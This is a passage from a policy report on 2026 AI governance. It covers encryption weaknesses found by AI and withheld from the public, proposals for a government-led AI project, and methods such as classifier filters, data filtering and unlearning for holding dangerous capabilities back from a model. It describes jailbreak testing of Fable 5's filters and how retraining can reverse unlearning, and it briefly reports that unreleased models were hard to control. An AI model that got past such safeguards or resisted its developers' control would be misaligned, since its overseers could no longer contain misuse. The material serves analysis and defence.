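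The limits of the subject would also be hard to define. A customer who asks a model to attack a cipher may be a thief or the cipher's designer testing its security. A filter that blocks the thief will sometimes block the designer too. Anthropic found that its new filter for Fable 5 similarly flagged harmless programming requests.

A pause could also leave companies knowing less about their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic abilities before release. It is unclear from the reports whether the pause covers these tests. If it does, a company might release a model without knowing that the model can find encryption weaknesses, and learn of those weaknesses only after a customer does.

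### Why Anthropic published its lattice results

On 30 November, two days before the official warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Several post-quantum ciphers rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Designers often use lattices with extra structure to keep keys short, but an attacker might be able to exploit that structure.

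One paper describes a faster attack on certain structured lattices, but the attack needs a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

Anthropic shared the results with the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing them (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break the US post-quantum standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum ciphers. NIST (2026), the government's standards agency, also said it remained confident in the standards.

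Anthropic and OpenAI say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to these papers. They do not explain why Anthropic published one set of findings and withheld the other, but the most likely reason is that criminals could use the withheld findings more easily. Nobody has a quantum computer able to run the lattice attack, so criminals cannot use it today. The withheld findings concern ciphers already in use, and if Valsorda is right, an attacker would need only ordinary computers to exploit them.

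Publishing the lattice results also helps defenders more than publishing results on the older ciphers would. Organisations are still installing lattice ciphers, and any problem with them is much easier to fix now than after everyone has switched. Defenders using the older ciphers mainly need to know that they should replace them, and officials can tell them that without revealing the attack.

Anthropic had made a similar choice in July. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms, though the weaknesses did not threaten systems in use, according to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) notes that the targets included reduced versions of AES. Cryptographers often attack a reduced version of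 a cipher to estimate the full version's safety margin.

The government's wishes may matter too. The government saw the lattice papers before publication, and Anthropic published them even though its cryptography research had reportedly been on hold since October. Either the model produced the results before the pause, or the pause did not cover this kind of work.

### How long can the secret last?

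The secret has to be kept until most people have replaced the weak ciphers, and some of the deadlines for replacing them are years away. The federal dates below come from Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June, as Matishak and Martin report.

| Who is moving to post-quantum cryptography | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, for its products and internal systems | By 2027 |
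| High-value and high-impact systems under the federal order, for keys | 2030 |
| The same systems, for digital signatures | 2031 |
| Federal agencies, to finish | 2035 |

NIST plans to retire older ciphers earlier than scheduled, according to Soghoian. Even so, the secret would probably have to be kept for several years to protect organisations that are slower to replace them.

An encryption weakness found by AI seems unlikely to stay secret for long. GCHQ was two to five years ahead of public researchers in the 1970s, when progress depended on a few people having the right idea. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses at most months apart, so a third company with a comparable model could probably do the same. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they found different ones, each might stay secret longer, but there would be more of them to protect.

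One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If they are right, a Chinese company would have a model as good as Anthropic's October model by January 2027. The estimates probably oversimplify the gap, and the company would also have to choose the right problem and spend enough computing power on it. If VandeHei is right that breaking encryption would take much more computing power, rivals may learn of the weakness well before they can exploit it.

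The warning itself also reveals information. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency does not say that anyone has broken them, and it suggests that RSA with a 3,072-bit key may serve as a stopgap. Valsorda based his theory on the choice of algorithms in this guidance, and foreign intelligence agencies can read it just as closely. Similarly, when the government sued *The Progressive*, it confirmed that the article was largely right.

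Soghoian thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will carry on with the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He is right that a monopoly wouldn't be permanent, but a delay of even six months would let companies such as Cloudflare protect a large share of internet traffic. This is a good reason to withhold the method briefly, but a much weaker one for stopping the research, which could reveal other weaknesses while there is still time to replace the ciphers.

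### Could the NSA keep a weakness for itself?

An attack on a common cipher would be extremely useful to the NSA's code-breakers. If it were kept secret to give defenders time to respond, the agency could use it in the meantime to read other people's messages.

In this case the NSA has acted mostly as a defender. It told operators to abandon vulnerable ciphers, which an agency that cared only about spying would not have done, because foreign governments can take the same advice. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued the warning sooner than the companies expected.

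But the warning doesn't remove the temptation, because many foreign organisations will take years to switch, and new ciphers cannot protect messages already recorded. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and it can presumably do the same.

Soghoian also asks whether the agency knew about the weaknesses before the companies found them. This is possible because the agency employs many mathematicians, but there is no public evidence that it knew. If it did know, it left American banks and hospitals exposed to protect a source of intelligence.

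Giving the NSA a first look at future findings would make this conflict of interest worse. This time two companies knew about the weaknesses and could press for a warning. If cleared researchers had to take the next discovery to the NSA first, the agency might be able to classify it before anyone outside could argue for disclosure. The government has a procedure for weighing such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian considers it biased. According to the *New York Times* report relayed by Faisal, the NSA has also been running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and closely guarding the results, so it may find weaknesses that no company knows about.

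The lattice papers suggest a partial safeguard. Outside cryptographers could examine a withheld finding in confidence, then tell the public which ciphers it affects and how urgently to replace them, without publishing the attack. Soghoian wants a similar arrangement, in which cryptographers are briefed and free to speak, and NIST rather than the NSA speaks for the government.

A limit on how long the NSA could hold a finding would also help. Under the 2020 satellite rules, temporary restrictions expire unless a cabinet secretary personally asks for more time. The reported proposals for cryptography include no such limit.

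## Proposals for a government-led superintelligence project

In 2026 the US government delayed and restricted models and reportedly asked for pauses, but companies still decided what to build. Several proposals would put the government in charge of development. Most would still let companies make money from AI, though they differ on when sales could start and who would approve them.

### A wartime project with a market afterwards

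In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts a national effort that need not involve formal nationalisation. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies might also merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He points out that this gives private companies an unusually large role in such a dangerous technology, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished weapon.

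Civilian products come last in this plan. Until the danger has passed, he expects the public to benefit from open-weight models that lag a couple of years behind the project. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind, so the government would have much less time than the plan assumes to prepare before everyone had similar models.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of its 32 recommendations in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The aim, according to The Washington Times (2024), was to surpass anything China had created. The commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave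 no specific investment strategy. The Manhattan Project offers little guidance on such a strategy, because the government was its only customer and it had no commercial products.

### Gladstone AI's offramp

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, pay more attention to the market. Their company, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a national project could work. They want the project to have an "offramp", a way to bring abilities developed in a secure facility into the ordinary economy.

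In one proposal, the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, security and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the specialists consulted for it doubted that the government could run frontier AI work from day to day, so private companies would do the development while officials supervised security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

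Harris and Harris also doubt that the government could pay for everything, given how much companies already spend. Investors would fund improvements in the models, perhaps with tax breaks, and receive profits from some of the results. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, preferably with money that does not expire at the end of the financial year.

The offramp would then work roughly like this:

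1. The project trains a new model in a secure facility.
2. Someone determines that the project can sell the model securely.
3. Customers pay to use it.
4. The profits go to the private investors.

The second step is the hardest, and Harris and Harris do not say who would take it. Companies running the project would have a financial reason to approve a sale. Energy Department officials would get the blame for a disaster but little credit for a useful product, so they might approve too few sales. Investors would push for release, because a model that stayed classified would earn them nothing.

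It is also unclear what selling the model "securely" would require. It could mean that nobody can steal the weights, that customers cannot do serious harm with the model, or that rivals cannot copy its abilities through distillation. Guarding the weights helps only against theft, and officials forced Fable 5 offline even though Anthropic had never released its weights.

Harris and Harris suggest dividing revenue among the companies in proportion to their stock market value at the time of a merger. This is simple, but it would reward companies for unrelated businesses. Google's parent company would get credit for its advertising business even if a smaller company had contributed the better model. Harris and Harris acknowledge that this formula could let large companies capture the body supervising them, though they think only the largest may be able to take part by then. They also leave open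 whether taxpayers would get a share in return for paying for security.

The NSA's classified hacking threshold fills only a small part of this gap, because it determines whether a commercial model needs extra review, not whether the model is safe to sell.

### A board that can stop the work

A possible answer to the question of who decides comes from Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse. She takes no position on whether a government project should exist, but in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* she proposes seven features to make one safer:

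- reporting and dissent channels
- rules for pausing work
- a board with binding authority
- internal audits and risk monitoring
- a division for tracking and negotiating with rival countries
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on using AI to automate AI research

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final decision. Someone who disagreed with a safety decision could remain anonymous by sending a representative to argue the case.

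The project would also pause at set points, such as before training a model, before using it internally, and before giving it access to more systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is acceptably safe. The work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

Her examples do not include a checkpoint for selling a model to the public, but one would be easy to add. The board would have the technical knowledge, and the legal authority from Congress, to act as Gladstone's missing certifier. However, Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A strict board would often have to refuse approval, and investors might wait years for returns.

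### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would include allied governments as well as companies in the project. Allies would share the cost and contribute what the United States lacks, such as Dutch and Taiwanese expertise in making advanced chips. The US government would probably still make the main decisions. Belfield thinks that companies would cooperate willingly only if they could profit, and that buying them outright would cost trillions of dollars.

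He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first on security. The rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

His main model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the multinational programme that developed the F-35. Partner countries' access to technology and subcontracts depended partly on how much they contributed. But only governments buy F-35s, so the programme is a poor guide to selling AI to the public. The CFM56 airliner engine, which he also mentions, is a closer comparison.

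Belfield proposes starting with a pilot and adding the remaining frontier projects if it goes well. For a set period, chip makers might then offer their best chips to the partnership first, or eventually sell them only to the partnership. A company outside the partnership could keep selling its existing models but would struggle to train better ones, so it would have little choice about joining even if no law required it.

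### Why the Genesis Mission is different

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is a programme for using AI in science, although the order described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the aim as building the world's most powerful scientific platform. The programme draws on the department's 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data.

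The Genesis Mission grew quickly in 2026. In July, the Department of Energy selected nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Washenko reported that several agencies were contributing (*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). A further round in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

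Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The government therefore relies on commercial AI for its flagship programme. It has not merged the companies, taken over their training or stopped them from selling the same models to other customers.

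Funding is a problem even at this scale. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the mission's director, has spent months asking Congress for more money. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil also rejected claims that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission. Gil describes his goal as an "Internet of Science", which sounds much more like shared research infrastructure than a secret race to superintelligence.

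### How likely is a government-led project?

The most careful attempt to estimate this is a three-hour online workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' backgrounds included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and AI companies.

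The organisers asked participants to suppose that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States develops an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. They asked how likely it was that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and received the final model to use as it wished.

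Participants first made private estimates. They then saw one another's figures and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 earlier American innovations, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. They did not have to reach a consensus. The revised estimates averaged 34% overall, 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
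|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory throughout | 4% |
| Private project nationalised partway through | 4% |
| One company compelled by law | 3% |

If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project.

The average 90% interval around the main estimate was wide, from 11% to 61%. It shows where participants thought an ideally informed forecaster's answer would fall, and it does not correct for having only 11 participants. Discussion changed their minds very little. The historical data was inconclusive, since the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the past AI developments. Weighting every category equally produced an estimate of 59%, well above what participants believed.

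Under the strict definition, officials could delay every new model, choose its first customers and get a copy of the finished weights without "leading" its development. The remaining 66% therefore includes many futures in which companies have much less freedom than now.

### Is AI more like electricity or a bomb?

Critics who see AI as "intelligence on tap" compare it to electricity. Bombers and submarines depend on electricity, but governments keep the weapons' designs secret without taking over power stations.

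Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a country benefits most from AI by using it widely, and that a secret military project would make people distrust the technology. They prefer the model of the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led. Apollo cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today, which is about as much as the Manhattan Project. An AI version would fund education, health care, safety research and energy as well as AGI itself.

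Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and national security still came first. Others add that frontier AI has a choke point that electricity lacked, the specialised chips needed for training. Both sides are partly right, because only a few abilities, such as hacking, come close to being weapons on their own. This supports special treatment for those abilities more than a takeover of the industry, and an open Apollo-style programme would still need a policy for them.

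### Who would hold the power?

A single project could give a few people control of an extraordinarily powerful technology. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Secrecy makes this harder to prevent because fewer people know what the project is doing.

Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be worse than government control. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, constitutions and military traditions have restrained public power for centuries. But he mostly compares the government with one dominant company. In 2026 several companies have comparable models, and each limits what the others can do. Merging them would remove that check before anyone knew whether its replacement worked.

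Harris and Harris would borrow safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons, such as requiring several people to approve major decisions. They also want a way to check the instructions people give to the most dangerous models. Checking instructions is harder than controlling a missile, because an operator can ask a model for almost anything. Belfield hopes that allies and companies would restrain the project by threatening to leave, but the threat would be weak once the project had all the best chips.

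Selling AI commercially would give the project's leaders another kind of power. If the project were the only source of the best AI, they could decide which banks, drug companies and newspapers got it first. The dispute over trusted partners raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and customers in that case can still buy a slightly older model from a competitor.

### Speed and secrecy

Many people also doubt that the government could move fast enough. Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be late and clumsy, and notes that Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his early nuclear research. To address this, Harris and Harris propose leaving daily operations to companies.

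In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a recent political science graduate, proposes an industry-led National AGI Consortium. He bases it partly on SEMATECH, a group of 14 American chip companies that split research costs evenly with the Defense Department from the late 1980s. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so it did not compete with its members. Pham's consortium likewise could not develop its own AGI products. It would arrange power connections and shared computing, and fund safety research that no single company would pay for. Congress would have to renew it every five years.

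The consortium is a sensible way to avoid relying on a slow government laboratory, and it would not interfere with commercial sales. But the companies would still train the frontier models, so the consortium would not settle what should happen when a model is too dangerous to sell.

Secrecy could also hide safety failures. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap" because too few people could check the facts. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent channels and audits are meant to prevent this. One advantage of a single project is that it could set a threshold for pausing work without worrying that a less careful American competitor would carry on.

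Internal channels are still a weak substitute for outside scrutiny when a project's leaders believe they are in a race. Outsiders were able to dispute the official case against Fable 5. If a secret project overestimated or underestimated a model, few people outside it would know enough to object.

### Predictions and events

Some researchers argued in 2024 that the government would pursue "soft nationalisation" rather than Aschenbrenner's project, gaining influence through many separate controls and taking full ownership only as a last resort. The controls include inspections, approval of customers, licences for training runs and seats on company boards. Companies would remain private and keep selling products, but with less and less freedom to decide how.

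| Expected in 2024 | Who expected it | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking | Aschenbrenner | Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April |
| A merger of the leading companies | Aschenbrenner | The companies still compete |
| Trillions of dollars from Congress | Aschenbrenner | Congress has provided nothing close to this |
| A coalition of democracies | Aschenbrenner | The June export directive shut out allies' citizens too |
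| Government access before release | Soft nationalisation | Developers can give officials up to 30 days |
| Government approval of customers | Soft nationalisation | Officials help choose trusted partners |
| Monitoring inside companies | Soft nationalisation | Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors |

Soft nationalisation has been the better prediction so far. Aschenbrenner was right that hacking would get officials' attention and that companies would "volunteer" under pressure, but he expected this to lead to a single project. Officials have instead used whichever controls were available, and there is no public sign that they have joined company boards or taken command of a training run.

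He expected the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, so he could still be right. But the government already influences which models reach the public, while investors pay for them and companies take most of the blame when something goes wrong. Officials would probably give up this arrangement only if companies began to refuse their requests, or if a model seemed too dangerous for any company to keep.

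## Whether dangerous capabilities can be held back from a general model, and for how long

Dividing the most capable models between commercial and classified use is worthwhile only if two conditions hold, whoever builds them. Developers must be able to separate a dangerous ability from the rest of a general model, or they will have nothing safe to sell. Rivals must also be far enough behind that withholding the ability protects people for a useful length of time.

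Developers have four main ways to hold back a dangerous capability from a general model. They can put filters around the model, leave the topic out of its training data, remove the knowledge after training, or sell a smaller model.

### Filters around one model

The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their filters. Anthropic placed classifiers around Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that check for hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the customer sees a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking filters.

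In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, so most customers were in effect using Mythos 5. But the rate of switching varied widely between customers. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist met the filters constantly, while a novelist might never meet one. In August it narrowed the biology filters, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

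The filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only a narrow range of requests past the filters, and these usually fall within that margin, such as routine debugging, rather than producing a working attack. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities at once and erase most of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

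Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none. Another tester sent the model single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. A thousand hours is also not much testing for a public product, since a thousand customers can match it by trying for an hour each.

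Anthropic thinks nobody can prevent every universal jailbreak. It hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. To catch them, it now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, which some businesses with confidential data will not like.

Filters can also work without the customer knowing. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that some limits on using Fable 5 to develop competing models would be invisible at launch. The model would give less effective help in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Neither a customer nor an outside researcher testing the model can tell from a weakened answer whether the model lacks an ability or the company is withholding it.

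The main advantage of filters is that a company can change them for different users without retraining the model. Anthropic, for example, plans to offer some biologists a version with the biology filters off and the hacking filters on. But the filters work only on computers that the company controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

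### Leaving a topic out of training

Filters on a model's inputs and outputs are no use for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can leave them out. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data can still work after release, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports tests of this method.

The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from a large set of training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). To simulate an attack, they retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

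A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The method therefore protects best against people who don't have that information and can't easily find it.

Dangerous biological knowledge is a good candidate for removal because much of it consists of particular facts and laboratory methods that appear in a small share of documents. A model can draft a contract or fix an app without them. Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does, and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. Debugging takes the same skill. A developer could delete every article on hacking from the training data and still end up with a model that finds flaws. To prevent this, it would also have to delete most of the code, and then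 programmers would have no reason to buy the model.

This argument is plausible but untested, since *Deep Ignorance* covers only biology. Knowledge of biology may also get harder to remove. The largest Chinese models of 2026 have about 300 times as many parameters as the ones in the study, and a more capable model may work out what a small one would have to remember. In Anthropic's tests, its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but Anthropic warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

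### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can also train a finished model further until it stops giving correct answers on a chosen topic, which researchers call unlearning. This is much cheaper than training a second model. A company that wanted both a complete model and one trained on filtered data would have to pay for two training runs, and Grogan cites an estimate of about $500 million for training GPT-4.5.

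Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so more training can bring the knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data resisted such retraining more than ten times better than models modified after training. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests.

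This matters less when a company keeps the weights, because its customers cannot retrain them freely. Unlearning could then add a layer of protection behind the filters. It would also make stolen weights less useful, at least until the thief retrained them.

### Selling a smaller model

The simplest method is to hold back the best model and sell a weaker one. A developer can do this without a filter and without knowing which abilities are dangerous, but customers lose useful abilities along with harmful ones.

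OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and a smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, in March 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5.4 scored 156 and the Mini 149. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August 2025, scored 150, so customers who could buy only the Mini would have been set back about seven months. In April the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, which scored 152. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap, but a company that sold only its smaller model would have struggled to keep customers.

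A smaller model is not necessarily safe. According to Anthropic, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, could write the exploit that alarmed officials in June.

For hacking, filters are the only one of the four methods that companies have shown to work while keeping most of a frontier model's value. The division therefore depends on keeping the weights secure and on foreign companies not releasing an equivalent model without filters.

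### How far behind are the rivals?

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the same figures are a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with attacks on simulated company networks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

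CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated the same model with its own benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that group's estimates, including one from October on the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports on a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have non-public questions.

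| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
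| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers have trained on similar questions. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in hacking, though there is a real chance that it is longer.

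It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. But Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

A sudden advance can temporarily lengthen a developer's lead. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits. Open-weight models that stayed about five months behind that trend would need roughly a year to match Mythos Preview. But OpenAI matched it within about a month, so rivals do not always follow the old trend. AISI warns against assuming either that open-weight models will make the same jump or that they won't.

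Once an open-weight model has an ability, using it can be very cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable. The hardware requirements also fall. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. When people can run a model on their own card, even the companies that rent out large computers cannot notice misuse.

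Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that restricting the hacking abilities of American models no longer makes much difference. He is right that restrictions cannot keep such abilities from criminals permanently, but AISI treats the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Open-weight models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The same article cites the objection that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

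### What the companies keep for themselves

These estimates leave out models that companies have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the unreleased models were "far more powerful" than the public ones and hard to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

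The length of the gap is not public, but release dates give a minimum. The public waited about two months for a model of Mythos Preview's class, from April until the launch of Fable 5 in June. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model by mid-August. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

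Some internal models may never go on sale. In August Anthropic disclosed one, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and for generating data. Model 2 was, however, a smaller advance than Mythos had been, and Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell.

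Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep all future frontier models for internal use. Customers would then buy products made with those models, in fields such as science and mathematics, without using the models directly. This would separate secret AI from commercial AI, but the companies would run the secret side. Nobody would need a government clearance to use the secret models, and the public would know only what the companies chose to disclose.

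Selling results also gives rivals less to copy, because they could learn far less about a model from one drug design than from a million answers to their own questions. However, secrecy does not remove the danger from the company's own use of the model, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### A worked example

Suppose an American company finishes a model with a new hacking ability, and a foreign company will release an open-weight model with the same ability L months later. Government officials and trusted partners can use the American model for R months before the public can buy it. Epoch AI's latest estimate of this lag for hacking is six to seven months, so this example sets L to 6.

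| Length of review (R) | Officials and partners have the ability to themselves for | The public can first get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | In month 1, from the American company |
| 3 months | 3 months | In month 3, from the American company |
| 9 months | 6 months | In month 6, from the foreign company |

The public always gets the American model R months late. Exclusive use lasts R months or L months, whichever is shorter, so it can never last longer than L. In the nine-month case, the last three months of review mostly stop the American company from selling something its customers can already download. The rules for imaging satellites would lift most restrictions at that point.

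If government testing and the open-ended trusted-partner phase under Executive Order 14409 together took more than six months, the order would delay American products for very little benefit. L could also be much shorter if the rival is another American company, as the encryption weaknesses showed.

With good filters, the company could sell a filtered version immediately and reserve only the hacking ability for trusted partners until month 6. A bank's lawyers would lose nothing, and its security team might get the full version early. With poor filters, officials have to make everyone wait for the entire model to protect the public from one ability.

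### How theft and distillation shorten the lead

Theft can reduce the lead over the thief to almost nothing. If a foreign government copies the weights in month 1, it has the capability five months before the open-weight release, provided it has the computers to run the model. Everyone else still waits until month 6, and American officials who do not know about the theft may keep planning around a six-month lead.

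Distillation is slower because a rival has to collect a model's answers and train on them, and it usually can't start until it can use the model. Suppose copying the ability takes D months from the start of public sales. The rival then catches up after L months without copying or after R + D months by copying, whichever comes first. If D is 3, which is only an assumption, a one-month review lets the rival catch up in month 4 instead of month 6. With a three-month review, copying would also take until month 6, so it would give the rival no advantage. A longer review can therefore protect the developer's lead by delaying copying, even though the review also uses up some of that lead.

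Filters also make it harder for rivals to copy a model's dangerous capabilities by training on its answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and Fable 5 passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they look like part of such an attempt. Fable 5's hacking filters should leave a rival with few hacking answers to train on. But a rival could still collect answers about ordinary programming, and a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking too.

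Distillation's effect on the present lag is hard to estimate. The estimates of four to seven months already include whatever rivals have gained from it, so the lag would presumably be longer without it. In August 2026 Epoch AI wrote that no open-weight model yet had the hacking abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic and OpenAI offered only through restricted programmes. This is consistent with the idea that rivals struggle to copy what they cannot use, but it is weak evidence, because only about four months had passed since the preview of Mythos and open-weight models would normally still have been behind.

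### China's draft export controls

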